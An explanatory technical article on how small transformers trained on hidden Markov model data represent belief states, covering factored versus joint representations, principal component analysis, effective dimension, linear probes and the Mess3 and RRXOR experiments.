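# How many dimensions a small transformer uses as it learns hidden structure

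## Hidden structure in a token sequence and what a predictor must track

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or arbitrary symbols) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To do this, it turns each position in the sequence into a list of numbers, about a hundred in a small model and thousands in a large one. In small transformers trained on artificial data, these numbers often vary together along only a handful of directions. Researchers who built the process that generates the data can often work out beforehand how many directions good prediction requires, then compare that with how many the network uses as it learns.

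### Next-token training and the residual stream

Training starts from random weights. The network reads a sequence and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the data. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9.

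On random data, the loss cannot reach zero because the next token cannot always be predicted with certainty. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) give the lower bound in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. At each position, the expected loss is at least the entropy of the true next-token distribution given the context, and it equals that entropy only if the model's probabilities match the true ones in every context. A model that ignores any past information that changes the next-token probabilities therefore has a loss above this bound.

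The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token position and uses as working memory. The name comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. Each layer reads the vector through a linear map and adds its own output, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers also bring in information from earlier positions. An activation is the value of this vector, or of another internal vector, for a given input. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. Single coordinates of the stream therefore have no special significance, and it makes more sense to ask about directions and subspaces.

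Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at points during training so they can see a representation form. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), each of the public Pythia language models has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

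A hidden Markov model is a machine with a few hidden internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with fixed probabilities. If it has d states, one d × d matrix per token and the starting probabilities describe it completely. The entry in row i and column j of $T^{(x)}$, the matrix for token x, is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j.

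Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, start from a process they call Zero-One-Random, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. It has three states, one for each beat of the cycle. With the states in that order, its matrices are

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

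Even an observer who knows both matrices cannot read the machine's position in the cycle directly from the tokens. The observer can at most assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the belief state, written as a row vector $\eta$.

The rule for updating it is Bayes' rule in matrix form. The probability that the machine now emits x and lands in state j is the sum over i of $\eta_i T^{(x)}_{ij}$, which is the j-th entry of $\eta T^{(x)}$. Adding up those entries gives the probability of seeing x at all, $\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Once x has appeared, the observer divides the first by the second:

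$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

To update the belief, the observer multiplies it by the matrix of the observed token and then normalises the result. An observer who joins Zero-One-Random at an unknown moment begins at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is a 1, the multiplication gives (1/6, 0, 1/3), which sums to 1/2, so the new belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 follows, the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the two tokens had come in the opposite order, only one state would be possible, and the belief would be (0, 0, 1).

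An ideal observer needs to keep only the belief. The probability of any future string $y_1 \dots y_k$ is $\eta\, T^{(y_1)} \cdots T^{(y_k)}\mathbf{1}$, which depends on the past only through the belief $\eta$. Two contexts that lead to the same belief therefore give the same probabilities to every possible future, however different the contexts look, and two contexts with nearby beliefs give similar probabilities. Distinct beliefs can also give the same probabilities to every future if the description of the process uses more states than it needs, as Riechers and colleagues note.

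A predictor must track more than next-token probabilities. In Zero-One-Random, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both "1 0" and "0 1". The token after that is always 0 following "0 1", but is 0 only a quarter of the time following "1 0". A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would treat the two contexts as the same, and would then give the wrong probabilities for the later token in at least one of them.

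This argument doesn't fully carry over to transformers, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens through attention and so doesn't have to compress the past into one vector. It might also predict well enough from only the last few tokens. The mathematics establishes which information is sufficient, but whether a trained network holds it in that form has to be measured. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, measured this in six open language models prompted with long token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They fitted a linear regression from activations to the correct belief (a linear probe) and tested it on positions left out of the fit. At the best layer, it accounted for between 83% and 99% of the variance in the beliefs, depending on the model and the process. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, predictions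 were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five tokens. The activations may therefore hold more information about the hidden state than the model uses in its output.

Beliefs over d states vary in d − 1 dimensions, because their entries add up to 1 and the last entry follows from the others. The possible beliefs form a line segment for two states, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Shapes of this kind are called simplices. The same count holds for generalised hidden Markov models, a wider class of processes in which the matrices obey the same algebra but the entries of $\eta$, now called the predictive vector, need not be probabilities. The wider class matters because some processes have a small description of this kind but no finite description in terms of ordinary hidden states.

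### Two processes at once

Now let two machines run side by side, each with two states. Each of these smaller processes is a factor. Say the observer's belief about the first is (0.8, 0.2) and about the second (0.6, 0.4), and that the two are independent. The pair of machines has four joint states, and multiplying gives their probabilities:

$$(0.8,\,0.2)\otimes(0.6,\,0.4) = (0.48,\ 0.32,\ 0.12,\ 0.08).$$

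The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which here means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other. A belief of this form is called a product belief. This one has four entries, but two numbers, 0.8 and 0.6, determine them all.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) works through a two-factor case of this kind and describes two ways a network could store the belief. A joint representation tracks the probability of every combination of factor states, which takes 4 − 1 = 3 dimensions for two factors with two states each. A factored representation tracks the belief about each factor in its own subspace, at right angles to the other, and takes 1 + 1 = 2 dimensions.

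Two numbers fix every product belief, but the joint version needs three dimensions because the product beliefs form a curved surface inside the tetrahedron. For example, the corners (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are both product beliefs, with the observer certain about both machines. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), is not the product of any pair of separate beliefs. Because the surface is curved, it does not fit in any plane, and its points spread over three directions. Counting directions can therefore tell the two representations apart. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and so detects the third direction.

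That midpoint is also where the factored representation fails. It describes an observer who doesn't know which state either machine is in but is sure that they match. Its marginals, meaning the separate beliefs about each machine, are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The uniform belief (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), held by an observer who knows nothing about either machine or how they relate, has the same marginals. A factored representation stores only marginals, so it maps both beliefs to the same point. It drops a single direction, (1, −1, −1, 1), which carries the correlation between the factors.

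A single token can produce a belief like this. Suppose the observer starts from the uniform belief, the two states never change, and each token reports only whether they match. If the first token is "match", the belief becomes (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). Every later token will also be "match", and an observer with the joint belief predicts this with certainty. An observer that keeps only the marginals gives "match" a probability of 0.5 each time, so its loss stays at 0.69 nats per token.

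Researchers designing inference algorithms met this problem long before anyone looked for it in transformers. Ghahramani and Jordan (1997), in *Factorial Hidden Markov Models*, pointed out that a hidden Markov model needs 2³⁰ states to carry 30 bits about the past, while 30 two-state variables can hold the same information. But they also found that this saving does not carry over to exact beliefs, because variables that evolve independently become dependent once the observer has seen an output that reflects all of them. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, replaced the exact belief with a compact approximation and analysed when the repeated errors stay bounded, so that an approximate belief can still be useful.

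With more factors the difference in cost becomes enormous. For N factors with $d_1, \dots, d_N$ states, the counts are

$$\text{joint: } \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n\Big) - 1, \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1).$$

Two three-state factors need 8 dimensions jointly and 4 in factored form. Five factors, the case in the 2026 experiments, need 242 jointly and 10 in factored form. Ten need 59,048 and 20.

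### When the factored representation loses nothing

Two conditions together make the cheap representation exact. The starting belief has to be a product, and the matrix of every token has to be a tensor product over the factors, $T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)}$ for two of them. Shai and colleagues call a process with such matrices conditionally independent. One line shows why a product belief then stays a product:

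$$(\eta_1 \otimes \eta_2)\big(T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)}\big) = \big(\eta_1 T_1^{(x)}\big) \otimes \big(\eta_2 T_2^{(x)}\big).$$

The normalising constant splits in the same way, into $\eta_1 T_1^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$ times $\eta_2 T_2^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$, so each factor's belief can update independently of the other. By induction, this holds for a context of any length. The "match" token breaks the second condition because its matrix, which has ones in the first and last diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, is not a tensor product of two smaller matrices.

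The condition allows the factors to influence one another. Suppose each machine emits its own symbol and each pair of symbols has its own token. The second machine's transition probabilities can then depend on what the first has just emitted. The token identifies both symbols, so a predictor can select the right matrix for the second machine and update the two beliefs separately. The states of the two machines may well be correlated across the whole data set, but the belief given the tokens so far is still a product. The condition on the starting belief is not very strict, because if the matrices have the product form, a belief that begins slightly correlated will generally drift towards a product as tokens come in.

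None of this determines which representation a trained transformer learns. The network's input is only arbitrary token numbers, which don't indicate that a token stands for several symbols at once, and a wide enough residual stream has room for the joint representation anyway. When the condition fails, the joint representation predicts better but uses more dimensions, and gradient descent might reach it immediately, late in training, or never.

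For a given network and process, we want to know how many dimensions the activations use, whether that number changes in steps or smoothly over training, and what makes it rise. The obvious candidate for what makes it rise is loss pressure, the further reduction in prediction loss that a richer representation would bring and that the gradient can follow. In the example of the matching machines, one extra dimension would reduce the loss by 0.69 per token.

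## How principal components and subspaces measure the dimensions a model uses

To count the directions a network uses, Shai and colleagues first build a matrix of activations, A. They run many sequences through one checkpoint and record the residual stream at a single point, normally after the last transformer block and before the final normalisation. M sequences of L tokens give M × L vectors, one for each context, and each vector becomes a row of A. In their main models each vector has 120 entries, so A has 120 columns.

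Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average row from every row. After this centring, $A^\top A$ is the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, which are all perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is proportional to the variance of the activations along component j. With the eigenvalues in descending order, the share of the total variance that the first k components carry is the cumulative explained variance,

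$$\mathrm{CEV}(k) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{d}},$$

where d is the width of the residual stream. The effective dimension at a threshold p is the smallest k for which CEV(k) reaches p. Shai and colleagues mostly use p = 95%.

Repeating the calculation at every checkpoint gives a curve of effective dimension over training. Keeping the inputs the same ensures that any change in the eigenvalues comes from the weights. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) uses fixed inputs in this way for hidden layers of image classifiers and other small networks. It also divides the covariance by the total variance, so the result doesn't change when the activations only grow in size.

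### One spectrum, several counts

Suppose the activations vary in only six directions, with these eigenvalues:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 60 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cumulative explained variance | 60% | 85% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The effective dimension is 3 at a threshold of 90%, 4 at 95% and 5 at 99%. Each count is correct for its threshold, although all six directions are present.

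Effective rank avoids the threshold. It treats the shares of variance $p_j$ (here 0.60, 0.25 and so on) as if they were probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

If k directions carry equal variance, the effective rank is k, and it falls as the variance becomes more uneven. For the six eigenvalues above, the entropy is 1.11 and the effective rank is about 3.0.

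The two measures can differ widely when many weak directions accompany a few strong ones. Suppose one direction carries 90% of the variance and a hundred others carry 0.1% each. Reaching 95% of the variance takes the strong direction and fifty weak ones, so the effective dimension is 51, while the effective rank is only 2.2.

Effective dimension and effective rank also behave differently over time, which matters when testing whether dimensions appear in steps. If a network has two active directions and the weaker one grows from 4.9% to 5.1% of the variance, the effective dimension at 95% jumps from 1 to 2, while the effective rank stays at about 1.22. A smooth change in the activations can therefore produce a step in a plot of effective dimension, so it's worth checking the cumulative curves before calling the step a transition.

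Both measured and theoretical dimension counts are hard to interpret without their variance thresholds. The joint beliefs of five three-state factors vary in 242 dimensions, but Shai and colleagues find that 135 components carry 95% of the variance. A measured effective dimension should therefore be compared with about 135, the value expected if a network used the joint representation. For comparisons between factors' subspaces, they concede that the 95% threshold is somewhat arbitrary and report that thresholds from 90% to 99% lead to the same qualitative conclusions. The terminology can also be confusing, as Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, call the threshold count "effective rank" and report it at both 80% and 95%.

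Centring can also change the count. If the six-direction cloud above sits 30 units from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to all six, an analysis without centring gives a seventh "component" of size 30² = 900. This component accounts for 90% of the new total of 1,000, so the effective dimension at 95% drops from 4 to 2.

Even a correct count doesn't show which directions the network uses. Two checkpoints can both have an effective dimension of 4 and share no direction, so the representation can keep changing while the curve stays flat. Krishnagopal measures this change as the distance between the covariance matrices of successive checkpoints, then divides the sum of these distances by the distance between the first and last checkpoints. The ratio is near 1 when the representation takes a direct route and larger when it takes detours.

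### What a linear probe can establish

Principal components don't identify the quantities they represent. To test whether the activations carry a particular quantity, researchers fit a linear probe, which predicts the quantity from the activation vector $a$ as $aW + \beta$, where the matrix $W$ and the offset $\beta$ minimise the squared error. The usual score is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. Ehrlich and colleagues fit their probes on 80% of the sequences and compute R² on the remaining 20%.

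Probes can score highly even on an untrained network. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' set-ups, they reached an R² of at least 0.83 on a network with random weights. Such a network still passes on the current token, and with only six tokens in the vocabulary, this can be enough to predict much of the correct belief. A linear probe on the embeddings can reproduce any function of the current token and its position. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore also fitted control probes for the beliefs of a different, randomly assigned sequence. These failed completely throughout training, which rules out a regression that could fit anything. For the true beliefs, the unexplained share of the variance shrank by a factor of 40 to 280 during training, which is much better evidence of learning than the final score.

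The fit also doesn't show whether a network represents the factors separately. The belief about one factor is a marginal of the joint belief, and a marginal is a sum of entries. A linear probe could therefore recover every factor's belief exactly from either the full joint representation or the factored one.

The directions that store two numbers can also be close together. Suppose a network stores a number $a$ along a line $u$ and a number $b$ along a line $v$ only 10 degrees away, so that the activation is $au + bv$. Because $u$ and $v$ are different directions, linear probes can recover both numbers perfectly. The probe for $a$ must be unaffected by $b$, so it must read along the perpendicular to $v$, which is 80 degrees from $u$, the direction in which $a$ moves the activation. Reading $a$ this way multiplies any noise along the perpendicular almost sixfold, so moving the lines further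 apart can help a network that relies on accurate values of both numbers.

The example shows how the direction a probe reads from can be nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the quantity is stored. Ehrlich and colleagues found a similar mismatch in trained transformers. They compared the subspaces of their probes with those of an "encoder", a regression that predicts activations from beliefs, the reverse of a probe. On a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for coinciding ones, the probe and encoder subspaces for the same factor had an average overlap of 0.05. They suspect that probes sometimes fit low-variance directions that track the belief but have little effect on the network's output.

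Testing whether a network uses a belief requires changing the belief and observing the output, because even a probe that fits well can't show that the output depends on the belief. Ehrlich and colleagues use the encoder's directions for one factor to replace the belief about that factor with the belief from another sequence, then run the rest of the network from the edited activation. They compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of an ideal observer whose belief about that factor has changed in the same way. If the two agree, the output depends on the stored belief as it should.

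### Finding the subspace of one factor

Shai and colleagues use a method they call "vary-one" to find the directions that belong to a single factor. Each token in their data encodes one symbol from each of several hidden processes, or factors. They fix the symbol sequences of all processes except one, generate many sequences for the remaining process, and collect the activations. At any position, the activations in a group differ only because of the process that varies, so subtracting the group's mean removes the contribution of the fixed processes. They repeat this for many choices of the fixed sequences and run principal component analysis on all the centred activations together. The first k components span the candidate subspace for the factor that varies.

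The result also helps distinguish joint from factored representations. Suppose two machines have two states each, and the observer's beliefs about them are (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q). In the joint representation, changing p moves the belief along the direction (q, 1 − q, −q, −(1 − q)), which is (0.9, 0.1, −0.9, −0.1) for q = 0.9 and (0.1, 0.9, −0.1, −0.9) for q = 0.1. Because the direction depends on q, the pooled activations spread over two dimensions. In the factored representation, changing p moves the activation along the same line whatever q is, so the pooled activations have one dimension. With five three-state factors, a single factor can account for up to 2 × 3⁴ = 162 dimensions in the joint representation but only 2 in the factored one.

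Vary-one requires holding the other processes fixed, which is impossible when they respond to the one that varies. In that case, Shai and colleagues use regression instead. They fit a probe for all the factors' beliefs at once, and the columns of W that belong to one factor span that factor's subspace. They then compute an orthonormal basis for the subspace (perpendicular vectors of length one), because the raw columns' arbitrary lengths and angles would distort any later comparison.

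Vary-one finds the directions in which the activations change when a factor changes, while regression finds the directions from which a probe can read the factor. Both methods find the same directions when the factors vary independently and their subspaces are at right angles. The 10-degree example and the encoder comparison show how much their results can differ otherwise, so a claim about separate subspaces should include the method used to find them.

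### Overlap, and why adding dimensions is a weaker test

Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in subspace $\mathcal{A}$ and any direction in subspace $\mathcal{B}$. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are orthonormal bases, the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ are the cosines of these angles. Shai and colleagues define the overlap as the average squared cosine:

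$$\text{overlap}(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{B}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i, \qquad m = \min(\dim \mathcal{A}, \dim \mathcal{B}).$$

Two planes that meet at a right angle in three-dimensional space still share a line. Their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, and their overlap is 0.5.

Shai and colleagues measure the drop in overlap during training against a baseline group of networks with fresh random weights. In an untrained network, the factors' subspaces overlap substantially because the same random weights process all of them. A low score after training is therefore a change from the starting point, even though two random planes in a space of 120 dimensions have an expected overlap of only 2/120, or about 0.02.

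As a second test, they compare the sum of the factors' effective dimensions with the effective dimension of all the vary-one data together. This test relies on a standard result from linear algebra, that the dimension of the space two subspaces span together equals the sum of their dimensions minus the dimension of their intersection.

Their appendix mistakenly states that the dimensions add only when the subspaces are orthogonal. The dimensions add whenever the subspaces share no direction, which is a much weaker condition. For example, two lines 10 degrees apart share no direction, so their dimensions add to 2, even though their overlap is cos² 10°, or 0.97.

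A variance threshold makes the test somewhat stricter, but not strict enough. If two lines 10 degrees apart carry equal and uncorrelated variance, a single component between them accounts for 99% of the total. The combined effective dimension at 95% is then 1, less than the sum of 2, so the test detects the overlap. At 30 degrees, the main component carries only 93%, so the combined dimension is 2 and the lines pass the test despite an overlap of 0.75. Equality is therefore poor evidence of right angles, although a sum that exceeds the combined dimension is good evidence of shared or nearly shared directions. The conclusion of Shai and colleagues that factors become nearly orthogonal has to depend on the overlap scores, which they measured separately.

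### What a count of variance misses

A low-variance direction may carry information on which the loss depends, and a high-variance one may carry nothing useful, because variance measures only size. Krishnagopal points out that the eigenvalues stay the same if the whole activation space rotates, but change under other invertible transformations, even when later weights compensate so that the network computes the same function. In the six-direction example, stretching the weakest direction tenfold would raise its variance from 1 to 100 and make it the strongest. If the next layer divided by ten, the predictions would not change. The problem affects even very simple cases, such as a three-state process whose second belief dimension falls below the threshold.

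Curvature, by contrast, can raise the number of principal components above the number of quantities represented. The angle alone specifies a point on a circle, but points spread evenly around the circle have two principal components with equal variance. This sensitivity to curvature is useful for product beliefs because it distinguishes a joint representation from a factored one. But when the source of a network's data is unknown, ten components could equally reflect ten independent quantities or a few that vary along a curved surface.

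Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions. Features that are rarely active can have directions that aren't perpendicular without interfering much, which is called superposition. If three features pointed 120 degrees apart in one plane, principal component analysis would find two dimensions, no matter how many contexts it included. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that their own counts have this limit, and also rely on probes and interventions.

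A network's effective dimension also depends on the layer, positions and inputs from which the activations are taken. In their four-block transformers, the first two blocks supply nearly all the information about the beliefs, but for one of the two factors the probes continue to improve up to the last layer. At early positions, the small number of possible inputs limits the count. After the first token, which is one of six, the activation can take at most six values, and six points span at most five dimensions. The marker that opens every sequence always produces the same activation, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave it out.

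### Activations, weight changes and training trajectories

All the counts so far describe activations at one checkpoint, with one matrix row per context. Studies of training also report the rank of weight changes, which is the number of singular values clearly above zero in the difference between a layer's current and initial weight matrices. A rank-one change adds one direction to the layer's output, scaled by one linear combination of its inputs. In some models this rank grows in steps, but it need not match the dimension of the activations. For example, the weight change has rank zero at the start of training, when random weights may already spread the activations over a hundred directions.

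Other researchers run principal component analysis on the training trajectory, with one row per checkpoint. Each row may contain all of the network's parameters or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 predictions on each of 512 sequences, or 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. The components describe how the network changes during training, not how many directions it uses to represent its inputs.

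Trajectories of this kind look low-dimensional even when nothing has been learned. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens to a point that takes independent random steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps. Any two steps are then almost perpendicular. The positions at two times have in common only the steps up to the earlier time, so the inner product between them depends on that time alone. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same pattern of inner products, whatever directions its steps took. In the limit of a long walk, the share of variance in component k is

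$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%. Twelve components are enough to explain 95% of the variance, and the effective rank is about 5, although each step went in a new direction.

The position along component k follows the curve $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, where t is the step and n the length of the walk. The walk moves steadily from one end of the first component to the other, while along the second it reverses at the halfway point and returns to where it started. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which a reader could mistake for a network that first moves towards one solution and then switches to another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and obtained almost exactly these curves. They also examined the parameters of two image classifiers during training, a linear model and the much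 larger ResNet-50, and found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

For this reason, a turn in a trajectory plot needs support from another measurement. Carroll and colleagues saw such turns in their transformers and took them seriously because the loss on unfamiliar tasks reached its minimum at the same points in training. They also found that the curves depend on the choice of checkpoints. Evenly spaced checkpoints gave noticeably different results from logarithmically spaced ones, which put more weight on early training. The effective dimension of activations doesn't depend on this choice, because it is calculated separately for each checkpoint and extra checkpoints only add points to the curve.

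## One hidden process: a three-state model and its two-dimensional beliefs

Much of this research began with Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state has its own token. At every step the machine stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x, or moves to one of the other states with probability x each. It then emits the new state's own token with probability α, or one of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2 each. In the experiments that Shai and colleagues published in 2024, α was 0.85 and x was 0.05. The matrix for the token A is the matrix of moves between states times a diagonal matrix, which holds the probability that each new state emits an A:

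$$T^{(A)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.075 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.075 \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} 0.765 & 0.004 & 0.004 \\ 0.043 & 0.068 & 0.004 \\ 0.043 & 0.004 & 0.068 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrices for B and C follow the same pattern, with 0.85 in the second or third place on the diagonal.

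An observer who has seen no tokens holds the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a first A changes it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B comes next, the observer first allows for the chance that the machine has changed state, which evens out the belief to (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). The observer then multiplies each entry by the probability that the state emits a B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and normalises to get (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The same two tokens in the opposite order give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), because the more recent token counts for more.

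All these beliefs lie in a triangle with one corner for each state. Applying the update for A to every point of the triangle produces a smaller triangle, with corners at (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59). B and C produce similar triangles towards the other two corners. After one token the belief must lie in one of these three triangles, after two tokens in one of nine smaller ones, and so on. The set of reachable beliefs is therefore a fractal, made up of three distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies. The whole fractal lies in the plane of the triangle, so the beliefs vary in two dimensions.

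### The 2024 experiment

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context window of ten tokens. They trained it only to predict the next token in sequences freshly generated from Mess3, and never gave it the states or the matrices.

The researchers then ran all 88,572 possible contexts that fit in the ten-token window through the trained network, and calculated the belief an ideal observer would hold after each one. They fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers at the end of the last layer to the three entries of the belief, and plotted its output for every context. The plot closely matched the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

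Repeating the regression at several checkpoints showed that the pattern emerged gradually. The regression error fell over training and was lower at checkpoints with lower prediction loss. But this error combines both belief dimensions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the network learned them together or one after the other.

### Could the regression have made the fractal?

When the result first circulated on an online forum, one reader suspected that the fractal came mostly from how the data was displayed, but withdrew the objection after learning that a single linear map takes the activations straight to the plot. A related worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that the regression is fitted to find the projection that best matches the fractal, so it might find a match in any sufficiently large cloud of points.

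The regression has little room to create the fractal itself, because it has only 65 adjustable numbers for each entry of the belief and has to place tens of thousands of contexts. Shai and colleagues tested this directly by shuffling the beliefs among the contexts, which kept the target fractal intact but broke its connection to the activations. The regression then placed every context at the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it on only 20% of the contexts, it placed the other 80% almost as accurately. The regression also produced a worse match at early checkpoints, even though it had the same number of adjustable numbers.

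These controls show that the activations encode the beliefs, but in Mess3 the beliefs contain no information beyond the next-token probabilities. With the parameters above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same formula holds for B and C. Balcells and colleagues point out that no linear probe can distinguish two quantities related in this way. A network that linearly represented only its next-token probabilities would produce the same fractal.

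It is also doubtful that the network uses the plane that the regression finds. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted an ordinary regression to the network from the 2024 experiment and recovered the beliefs almost perfectly. But when they moved activations within the regression's plane, as if to change the belief, the output barely changed. The variance along the regression's directions was only about 10⁻⁸. They then searched directly for the plane in which changes had the correct effect on the output, and found that the larger angle between the two planes was 89.8 degrees.

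The formula for the regression explains how this can happen. The weight that a probe puts on a principal component is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance of the component with the belief}}{\text{variance of the component} + \lambda/n},$$

where n is the number of data points and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has λ = 0, so a component with almost no variance can receive an enormous weight if it has even a slight covariance with the belief. With a suitable penalty, the probe read the beliefs less accurately, but the variance along its directions rose to about 5 and moving activations in its plane changed the predictions nearly as the theory requires. So the network does use the beliefs, or the equivalent next-token probabilities, and it stores them in strong directions that principal component analysis can find.

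### Beliefs spread over several layers

Shai and colleagues wanted to test whether a network keeps more than its next-token predictions. They needed a process in which different beliefs can lead to the same prediction, as they can in Zero-One-Random. They used Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The next bit has a 50% chance of being 1 both before a triple starts and after its first bit, so the prediction is the same although the beliefs differ. The process has five states, and its 36 reachable beliefs vary in four dimensions.

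The regression failed on every individual layer of a transformer trained on RRXOR, including the final one, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of all the layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs agreed well with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), and much less well with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token.

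The joined vector gives the regression many more numbers to work with, so its length alone could account for some of the improvement. The extra length would not explain why the error fell along with the loss during training, as it had for Mess3. The network also did not have to hold the beliefs in linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so.

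Their explanation for the spread is that the last layer only has to supply the next-token probabilities, so the network can drop other distinctions before that layer. For RRXOR, those probabilities are determined by one number, the probability of a 1, so measuring the effective dimension only at the final layer could miss three of the four belief dimensions.

### Why attention first builds an approximate belief

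Bayesian updating processes the tokens in order, because each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention head processes all positions in parallel. For each position, it takes a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones. In the first layer, the vector from an earlier position can depend only on the token there and its position, not on the tokens before it.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a predictor with this restriction could do. It can start from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing, $\pi$, and add a separate correction for each token. For Mess3, their formula amounts to

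$$r = \pi + \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} \zeta^{\,n}\,\big(b_{z_{d-n}} - \pi\big), \qquad \zeta = 1 - 3x.$$

Here d is the number of tokens so far, $z_{d-n}$ is the token n places back, and $b_z$ is the belief after seeing only the token z. The factor ζ is the fraction of any deviation from uniform belief that remains after one step of the machine, so older tokens affect the belief less.

With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the sequence A, B gives a constrained belief of about (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), close to the exact belief of (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). After a long run of A's, the constrained belief in state A is 0.93, while the exact belief is 0.82. The exact update moves the belief less with each repetition because the observer already expects an A, while the constrained version adds the same correction every time.

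Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with various values of α and x, and examined the residual stream after the attention heads and before the feed-forward block. The vectors that attention added pointed in three directions, one for each token, toward the corners of a triangle. The weights on these vectors hardly depended on the tokens and decreased with distance as ζⁿ, as the formula requires. The resulting pattern was a fractal, but it differed from the pattern of the exact beliefs. It matched the constrained beliefs closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and less well outside that range. The feed-forward block, which works on each position separately, then reshaped this pattern into that of the exact beliefs.

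The formula also predicts when one attention head will be too few. If x is greater than 1/3, ζ is negative and the corrections must alternate in sign from one token to the next. A single head can't produce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. In experiments with x above 1/3, one-head networks learned a distorted triangle, while two-head networks learned the correct one, with their heads pushing in opposite directions.

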